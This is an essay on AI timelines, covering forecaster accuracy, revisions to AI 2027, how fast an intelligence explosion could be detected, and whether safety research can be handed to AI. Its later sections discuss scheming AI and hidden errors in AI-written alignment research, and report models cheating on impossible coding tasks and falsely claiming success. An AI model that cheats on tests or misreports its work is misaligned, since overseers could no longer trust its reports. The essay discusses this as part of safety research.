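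Current rules shorten the delay only a little. California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and under the EU's code of practice, developers report how they have used a model. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what developers must disclose about models they use internally. They suggest that companies report benchmark scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

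Even someone who saw everything inside a company would need time to tell an acceleration from ordinary ups and downs. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much time in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random times. If progress is steady, their average rate stays the same, while in an intelligence explosion each improvement makes the next come sooner. An ideal observer sees every improvement, knows both possible patterns, and waits until the chance of confusing them is at most 5%. The paper's example starts from a doubling time of about 4.5 months and assumes returns to research high enough for an explosion. The explosion then takes about 17 to 25 months on average.

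| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer has to see | Average months until the observer can tell | Average months left (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.85–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

Small improvements give an observer plenty of data early on. But if progress comes in a few large jumps, most of the available time has passed before there are enough of them to show a pattern, so waiting for certainty is a poor plan. If each improvement is a doubling, even a twelve-month response that starts on the first day comes too late in 14% of cases.

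Li and colleagues stress that these figures are not forecasts, and nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because the size of an "improvement" doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data. Real observers see much less than the ideal one, but they have evidence that the model leaves out, such as METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff.

More regular access of this kind would reduce both delays. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like that of employees, assess the companies continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. By the time the next quarterly report comes out, the last one can be up to three months out of date. In the doubling row of the table, the observer has less than two months left on average, so evaluators would have to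 raise the alarm between reports. The paper also calls for clear procedures for doing that.

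## Whether forecasters have overestimated the time left

Outsiders who learn about internal models months late will tend to put the critical date too far in the future. Some people in AI safety think forecasters have made this mistake for years. Nobody can check the claim directly, because a critical date might pass without anyone recognising it. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, products and revenue, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

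Forecasters have expected some AI developments too late and others too early, sometimes in the same forecast. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post about what he expected from AI over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post but lists some misses. AI first beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had not expected that until 2025. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

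### Tests that AI passed early

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

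| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These misses are large, but the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The Olympiad question has also been settled only because AI succeeded early. If AI had needed until 2035, the question would still be open, and nobody could yet say that forecasters had underestimated the time needed.

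The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 32 times too high. Individual forecasters also did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is only a mild argument for trusting trends in AI, because some of the formula's success came from questions about things that change slowly.

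A later panel run by the institute made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems that its designers keep updating so that models cannot have memorised the answers. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

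The result is less surprising than it looks, because there were only 15 hard problems. A reader commented under the post that the best four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast was about two, so the experts were off by about three problems, and a model that solves five out of 15 could have a true success rate of roughly 15% to 60%. Later models could also score lower on newer problems. But the experts were forecasting the best score any model would reach, and that can no longer be below 33%.

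The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizon. In April 2026, the best model's horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

Experts tend to give earlier dates when they answer the same question again. In AI Impacts' surveys of published AI researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier answers were not very well thought out, and the later ones may not be either.

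The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller change. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants who answered twice changed their rating by a point or less, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much.

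Experts also disagree too much to be treated as a single forecaster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030, so GPT-5.2's result should not have surprised them much.

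### Predictions that came true late or not at all

People who made bold predictions mostly underestimated the time left. *2025 in AI predictions* grades some of these predictions, and rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of that year, meaning an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems, but it did not.

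Any list like this is harder on people who expect AI soon, because only early dates for general AI have passed so far. A prediction of general AI for 2025 can be wrong by 2026, when it is still too early to fault a prediction for 2060, so all the failures are short forecasts.

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid this problem because everyone's can be checked on the same day. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters somewhat overestimated progress in 2025, although its author didn't think the group should change its views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make higher forecasts. Epoch points out that the two views don't have to go together, since someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think general AI is far off because benchmarks measure progress toward it poorly. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore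 only weakly support a forecaster's date for general AI.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known forecast of short timelines, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting general AI by 2027. The scorecard rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade. These are one person's judgments, and the essay's main prediction hasn't come true so far.

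### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best test of a short forecast because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years after its start would take a little over three years. The later figure of 75% reduces this to two years and eight months.

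The average hides large differences between the predictions. In the scenario, AI agents score 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that the best actual score was slightly lower, at 80% in August and 82% at the end of September. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, as one of its authors noted in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

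Coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, got a grade of only 17%. In the same comment, the author explained that this was mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the start of 2025. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project's revised estimate puts the uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. Their error was larger for where AI stood in early 2025 than for how fast it would improve from there.

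### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

Around the end of 2025, newspapers reported that the scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, had "rolled back his timeline", as the Irish Examiner put it in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He and his colleagues had moved their dates later, but by less than the headlines implied. They explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared their old mode (the single most likely date) with their new median.

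The mode is usually much earlier than the median, because a date can come many years later than expected but only a little earlier. The forecaster in the previous section had a median critical date two years away, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, so her mode is 2 × e^(−0.64), or about one year away. If she said "most likely in about a year" in January and "median two years" in February, a journalist could report a delay of a year although she hadn't changed her mind. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group tried to describe what it thought most likely for the main developments, then filled in details that were each improbable. It gave the specific goals that the AI develops in the scenario perhaps a 10 or 20% chance.

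Many others moved in the same direction at the same time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes how people shortened their forecasts in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of the year had lengthened them past their starting point (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin, 2026). Metaculus's median for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and July 2026.

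The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. Its medians for the Automated Coder changed as follows:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In about eight months, the time Kokotajlo expected to have left fell from nearly four years to 15 months. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that SAR, a more advanced milestone, would arrive before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues came to expect it in 2027.

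New data explain part of the April revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because newly tested models stayed on the faster trend. Another part came from Kokotajlo's judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, even with no faster progress along the trend.

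If forecasters are well calibrated, nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Three moves in the same direction are slight evidence of a bias, since a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row a quarter of the time. The acceleration that the group inferred in November is better evidence, because it had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's August model. Suppose he had thought there was a 10% chance that his model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of such an acceleration if it was. After seeing the acceleration, he should raise that 10% to about 58%, or to less if he doubts METR's measurement.

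### AI that can do tasks but not jobs

Even when AI reaches a benchmark score as early as forecast, its practical effects can lag. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) compares several tests that come progressively closer to a real job. One of them, GDPval, consists of well-defined assignments from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By the summer of 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the later graders were AI systems.

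The models did much worse when nobody had defined the task for them. In a simulation of running a vending machine, they ended with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and invented a floor plan for its outdoor-seating application. After two months, the café had spent $16,000 of its $18,000. Most new cafés run by humans fail too, so Wiblin counts this as a partial success. He considers the slow progress on messy work the only major evidence in 2026 for a later date.

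Ord thinks the lag could last a long time even after AI becomes superintelligent. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares such a system to a brilliant graduate who still has to start in an entry-level job. Chief executives learn some of what they know by living through recessions and crises, and running many copies of an AI cannot make the next recession come sooner. He guesses that AI would need between six months and 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

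Revenue has not lagged in the same way. Anthropic's reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, and Wiblin says almost nobody expected it to grow so fast. Customers evidently find AI useful long before it can replace an employee.

A lag gives people more time if they would lose control through AI spreading across the economy until withdrawing it would be too disruptive, as in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, because a slow spread delays that point. It gives them no extra time if the danger is a misaligned system improving itself inside an AI company, since the system wouldn't need to be able to run a café to do that.

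### Why some forecasts were too late

The panel's answers on METR's time horizon suggest that the experts expected exponential growth, but at its old pace. Their answers imply an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months. The horizon grew at that rate until mid-2024, but since then it had doubled about every four months, which would give roughly 6.4 hours by December. This is rough evidence against the common explanation that people mistake exponential growth for linear growth.

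The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. If it rose from 3.4 hours by the same number of hours each month as the experts expected for 2026, it would get there around September 2028. The median superforecaster answered 2028, which linear thinking may explain. The median expert answered 2030, which is too late for linear thinking to explain. This suggests that the experts expected progress to slow down, although the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

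Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed a different explanation in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% did. The students could all see the smoke but didn't want to be the only ones to panic. A fire alarm solves this because everyone hears it and knows the others hear it too. Yudkowsky argued that no event will do the same for general AI, so people who wait for one will wait until it is too late. He added that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them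 flew in 1903.

Events in late 2025 fit this argument fairly well. According to Wiblin, the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it had before, and GPT-5 was exactly on trend. But people considered GPT-5 a flop, and the mood turned gloomy. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Many other programmers changed their minds that December, after using Claude Opus 4.5. They were responding to a product they could try, although the trend had been visible for a year.

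In a March 2026 passage that Wiblin quotes, Christiano wrote that AI progress was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2019 and 2021. He thought there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and that people were "flying blind". This is close to the situation Yudkowsky describes, in which the evidence is consistent with a very early date but doesn't establish one.

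But people can also react to false alarms. In early 2025 the first reasoning models convinced many forecasters that general AI was near, and by the end of the year those forecasters had changed their minds. Yudkowsky's argument is also hard to test, because one can accuse anyone who predicts a late date of waiting for a signal, whether or not they have good reasons for the date. It is more convincing as an explanation of why people are slow to act than of why their dates are wrong.

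Reliance on public models explains one recent error well. In July 2026, Wiblin took Claude Mythos for a one-off jump, probably due to the model's unusual size, though he warned that two data points could not settle this. METR later examined unreleased models, which showed that the faster pace had continued. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, says the companies also run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

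However, inside access does not fully prevent forecasters from overestimating the time left. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Why other forecasts were too early

In the interview mentioned above, Ord lists 14 mistakes that people make about AI timelines. He thinks his friends and colleagues are too confident in short timelines, and most of the list concerns their errors. Sorted by their likely effect, the mistakes are:

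| Likely effect | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Dates that are too early | Treating AI research as a series of small tweaks; treating it as mere programming; forecasting what could happen instead of what will; assuming the current benchmark is the last one; assuming inputs keep growing at the same rate; confusing intelligence with capability; assuming all capabilities arrive together; trusting answers that look impressive |
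| Dates that are wrong in either direction | Extending a trend without knowing where the finish line is; ignoring error bars; dismissing experts who disagree; using the same words for different forecasts |
| Bad decisions based on a reasonable forecast | Treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual; choosing the plan that one would regret least instead of the one that does most good |

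The mistake about benchmarks has a long history. AI repeatedly goes from a poor score on a test to a nearly perfect one, and each time people discover another ability that the test didn't cover. Ord says there may be one more such ability to discover, or ten. In his example from mathematics, calculators took over the arithmetic that once filled about half of a mathematician's working time, and software later took over the algebra. If AI takes over proofs, mathematicians would still have to decide which questions are worth asking, unless AI learns to do that too.

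Ord also expects the inputs to grow more slowly. AI companies have expanded quickly by spending more and by taking chips that would have gone to other uses, and neither can continue for long. His median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a century away. He chose that milestone because he sees it as the deadline for alignment. He gave the interview in July, four months before METR's report, and even then he said he could not rule out that such AI was nine months away.

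Ord thinks governments make a more serious error in the opposite direction by giving far too little weight to the chance that general AI arrives very soon. Wiblin adds that those who do expect it soon often barely change what they do.

Incentives also favour short forecasts. AI companies find it easier to raise money and hire people if investors and researchers believe general AI is close. People who believe this are also more likely to join such a company or spend time writing scenarios about it. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings. Kokotajlo and colleagues give insiders' short forecasts a little weight, because there would be good reason to doubt that an Automated Coder will arrive by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected it. The argument is sound but weak, because a company with thousands of employees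 will include a few who hold almost any given view.

Companies can have incentives to understate their progress as well as to exaggerate it. A company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to look slower, and METR found that Anthropic's public August report understated the company's acceleration.

Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year. Redwood also guessed that by early 2027 AI might speed up research engineering inside AI companies about twofold. If METR's central estimate of the speedup in overall progress is right, Anthropic had probably passed that level by October 2026, because overall progress speeds up by less than engineering does. Redwood may therefore have underestimated the speedup, even if it is right that Anthropic's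 date is too early.

### The record by forecaster and question

Whether forecasters overestimated the time left depends on who they were and what they predicted:

| Forecasters | Question | Error so far |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and expert panels | Benchmark scores and time horizons, up to a few years ahead | Mostly expected too little progress |
| Forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison | Progress during 2025 | Expected slightly too much |
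| *AI 2027* authors | Measurable progress during 2025 | Expected about one and a half times the actual pace |
| AI Futures Project | How much AI would speed up research by November 2026 | Expected too little, if METR's estimate is right |
| Company leaders and enthusiasts | Human-level AI by 2025 | Too early |
| All of them | General AI after 2026 | Unknown |

The case that forecasters have overestimated the time left is strongest for expert panels and for tasks whose results a computer can check. Someone who takes a date from such a panel should probably move it earlier, but the record doesn't show by how many years, because the errors are in forecasts of test scores and the panel's date is for AI that can do whole jobs. The size of the correction also depends on whether AI research is mostly checkable work. If so, the panels' errors on mathematics and programming are a good guide to their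 errors about SAR, but if research depends more on judgment, the café in Stockholm may be the better guide.

Past overestimates don't give people who already expect AI soon a reason to move their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts already account for the surprise that its August forecasts missed, so subtracting more time for past overestimates would count that surprise twice. Progress in 2025 was also slower than in the project's scenario, which is a reason for some caution about 2027.

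Asking only the most accurate forecasters doesn't help either, because nobody has a track record on the critical date. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between how well people did on the questions with known answers and how large they thought the long-term risks were.

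## Which safety work must start early and which can wait

People have to choose what to work on without knowing the critical date, so it helps to know which work suffers most from a late start. Some safety work takes a fixed number of months however many people join in. Other work gets easier as AI improves, so people who do it today may waste much of their effort.

### Ord's advice for a distant deadline

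In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord gives one reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less clearly people can see what it will look like. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

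He also found four reasons to start early. Course setting means working out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as education or better management, brings benefits for longer if it comes first. Growth turns an hour of work today into many hours later, through investment or by recruiting other people. The last reason is serial depth, which means that some work has to be done in sequence, as each storey of a skyscraper has to wait for the one below.

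Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or earn the field some academic respect.

This advice was based on the assumption that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. Ord took that figure from a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among the leading researchers in the survey was 2050.

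### The same advice with one to three years left

Investing money and building a movement lose the most value when the deadline is near, because both need time to grow. Ord noted that invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. At a real return of 3% a year, it would buy only 6% more after two years. He also thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours later. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement with many members in AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Even at 25%, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years, and two years add only 56%.

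Long training is also harder to justify when timelines are short. If a researcher has T years left and spends t of them in training, she gets more done overall only if the training multiplies her output by more than T ÷ (T − t). A year of training has to raise her output by about 3% if she has thirty years left, but has to double it if she has two. Short training still makes sense with two years left, since a month spent learning to use AI agents well needs to raise her output by only about 4%.

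Course setting loses less of its value when time is short because it can be quick. Suppose a team with 24 months left spends one of them checking whether it is working on the right problem, and there is a one-in-five chance that the check leads it to work that is twice as useful. The check uses about 4% of the team's time but raises its expected output by about 15%.

Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, when researchers had to guess what dangerous AI would be like. They can now study models that deceive people and cheat on tests. A near-critical model may still fail in ways nobody has seen, but waiting for it leaves much less time to fix those failures.

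Ord felt least certain about serial depth. He couldn't say how many years ahead work that must be done in sequence had to begin, and examples from business seemed to take a couple of years at most. A two-year chain of stages is no reason to hurry when thirty years remain, but it would take up all the available time if there were only two years left.

### Serial and parallel research

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute centres his argument on serial work, meaning research steps that must be done one after another. In his toy model, aligning general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that 180 people could do at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and hiring more people doesn't shorten a chain.

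Suppose general AI is 26 years away, and some research brings it two years closer while completing all 900 person-years of the parallel work. That leaves only 24 years for serial research that takes 25, so the alignment work isn't finished in time. Soares was answering researchers who defended their work by saying it advanced alignment more than it advanced AI capabilities. He thought most of them were using up serial time to get parallel work done, when parallel work was not the bottleneck.

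In his view, observing how an AI system behaves is mostly parallel, because many people can do it at once. Theory is mostly serial, because it depends on finding the right concepts, and a field may have to replace its concepts several times.

A commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is much more parallel, as fast technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody works that out, many engineers could help.

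Another commenter thought people might never need a complete theory. A rough "craft" of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help people improve the craft in time for the one after. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives this view some support, since AI agents found working fixes for known failures within hours without new theory. But the experiment tested small models, and Soares's argument is about systems that people would have to understand much better before trusting them.

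One can see how much the serial part matters without settling how large it is. Let S be the years of serial work, P the person-years of parallel work and n the number of people. Then

time = S + P ÷ n

Suppose S is 1.5 years, P is 10 person-years, and the time available is 1.25 years, which is how long four years of AI progress took in the earlier acceleration example.

| People | Time at today's speed | Time if AI makes the serial part four times as fast |
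|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.38 years |
| 100 | 1.6 years | 0.48 years |
| 1,000 | 1.51 years | 0.39 years |

At today's speed, no number of people can meet the 1.25-year deadline, because the serial part alone takes longer than that. Going from ten people to a hundred saves almost eleven months, and adding another 900 saves about one month. If AI made the serial part about 1.3 times as fast, a hundred people could just meet the deadline. If AI made it four times as fast, a hundred people would need only about half a year, but ten people would still be late, so AI's help doesn't remove the need for staff.

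The formula also gives the value of an early start. Suppose a hundred people will be working on the problem by next year. A researcher who completes a month of the serial part today brings the finish forward by a month, while a month of work on the parallel part brings it forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours.

This comparison assumes that she can tell the serial part from the parallel part and that the serial part can begin now. Another of Soares's commenters noted that people may need the results of parallel research to identify the serial work. Some serial steps also can't start early, because they need a near-critical model.

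### Limits on adding researchers

The formula overestimates how much large teams can do, because it assumes that a hundred people never duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research can't be fully parallelized. Two factories produce twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced no more than one team would. Experiments also have steps that must happen in sequence, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence.

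Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, discusses these limits in research that makes AI more capable, where they would slow a takeoff and give people more time. The same limits apply to a company that sets a million copies of a model to work on safety. The copies have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. But copies can share code and experiment logs without years of education, and he expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

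Both effects show up in the data from Chen and colleagues. When they removed the forum where five agents shared results on reducing flattery, the improvement fell from 23% to 17% of what was possible, though they ran each version only once. Of the methods the agents proposed against flattery, 98% were versions of one technique, in which the model learns from better answers it has produced itself. More agents would probably have tried more versions of it. The lack of variety may matter less than it seems, because across the ten failures, agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not get better scores.

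People can study the problem before the critical period. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research task for a fixed time, to see when additional agents start repeating each other's work. A company that had done this for safety research would know how much of its computing power that research could productively use.

### When waiting for better AI costs little

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports that some people in AI safety think most of the work that matters will happen in the critical period and that present work is marginal. The post suggests these people may lack ideas, but grants that their view has some logic. If AI will do most alignment research, people might do better to learn how to get safe work out of it than to struggle with the research themselves.

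Some projects can be put off with little delay to the result. Suppose a project takes twelve months at today's speed, and AI will make such work four times as fast nine months from now. A team that waits for the AI finishes in month 12. A team that starts today has three months of work left when the AI arrives, does it in about three weeks, and finishes just before month 10. Waiting therefore delays the result by a little over two months and frees the team for nine. This is worthwhile if the project has more than two months of slack, but not if it lies on the critical path. Waiting also carries the risk that the AI arrives late or can't do the work.

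*"Endgame Safety" for AGI* argues against waiting by comparing it with a plan in which researchers do what they can now and continue later. The second plan is plainly better if waiting means doing nothing. But most researchers who postpone one project will work on another in the meantime, so they still have to decide which to do first.

### Whether people could trust the AI's research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in detail for handing alignment research to AI. His target is AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this would be much easier to build than aligned superintelligence, and that it could then help people align superintelligence. If humans can align superintelligence by themselves, they can also reach this easier target first.

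How far people can trust safety research done by AI depends on the kind of research. People can check some of it with experiments or formal proofs, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Conceptual research is harder, because people can evaluate an answer only by thinking about it, and they often disagree. He would therefore have AI do a huge amount of the checkable research first, including research on better ways to evaluate the rest.

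Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a further step, in which AI does virtually all the work of developing its successors and also makes the strategic decisions. It recommends using AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. The AI also must not be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even with AI that isn't scheming. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what test results imply about a model's behaviour in the real world. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. AI also makes mistakes that reviewers don't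 expect. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining many results adds another source of error, because they may all rest on the same false assumption. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and AI agents then produce ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would have made them come out favourably whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though reviewers have found no mistakes in any of the papers.

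In most sciences, later experiments would expose such an error. Here, people might discover it only after a company had deployed a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more hidden errors from AI than from human researchers, but they don't measure the difference. Current models do sometimes work dishonestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

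This makes research on checking AI's work urgent, because people need the methods before they start to rely on the AI. Bowkis and colleagues list experiments that could begin with today's models. In one, an AI takes over a research project halfway through, and researchers compare its conclusions with those of the original project, which came out too late to be in its training data. In another, one team hides errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

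### How much time there would be to use it

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humans could also do expert-level alignment research, so somebody would probably have AI that can do this research for a while before losing control. The plan to automate alignment research depends on how long that period lasts. He thinks rushing the research during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and that extra time would still be valuable even if the automation worked.

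*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of how much safety work could be done with AI's help. On what he calls quite optimistic assumptions, researchers might have one year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. That would be about 13 years' worth of work, but he thinks they might lose half of it to integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, leaving about six years' worth.

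If better preparation reduced the loss from a half to a quarter, it would add about three years' worth of research, more than most teams could do by hand before the critical period. The benefit is smaller when less time is available. If people had the tenfold AI for only three months, they would get two and a half years' worth of work before losses and a little over one year's worth after them.

Unfinished human research might help too. According to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, people should start research agendas they have no hope of completing, because AI could take them up later. Without these agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

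The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers mixed evidence on this. In single runs, agents achieved 29% of the possible improvement when they had a survey of earlier research and 21% when they didn't. But starting from a researcher's idea made no difference. The agents apparently benefited from the existing literature but did not need anyone to choose a direction for them. However, they were working on failures that have benchmarks. An agenda could be worth more in conceptual research, where agents have no score to check their work against. Even then, it would only help if the people who run the AI companies, or the AI systems they listen to, judged it worth pursuing.

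### Which deadline to plan for

Someone who is unsure when AI will automate AI research can plan for an early date or a late one. In a January 2026 note, Forethought compares people's leverage, meaning how much good they could do, in each case. It considers three dates for full automation: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each one is.

For work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover, the calculation is

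leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

People usually look only at the first factor, which tends to be larger on short timelines because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Two people at Forethought estimated the second factor separately, and both found it highest for 2035. A very early date makes it more likely that a handful of people will hold most of the power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. One valued the 2035 future 29% more highly than the 2027 future, and the other 54% more highly.

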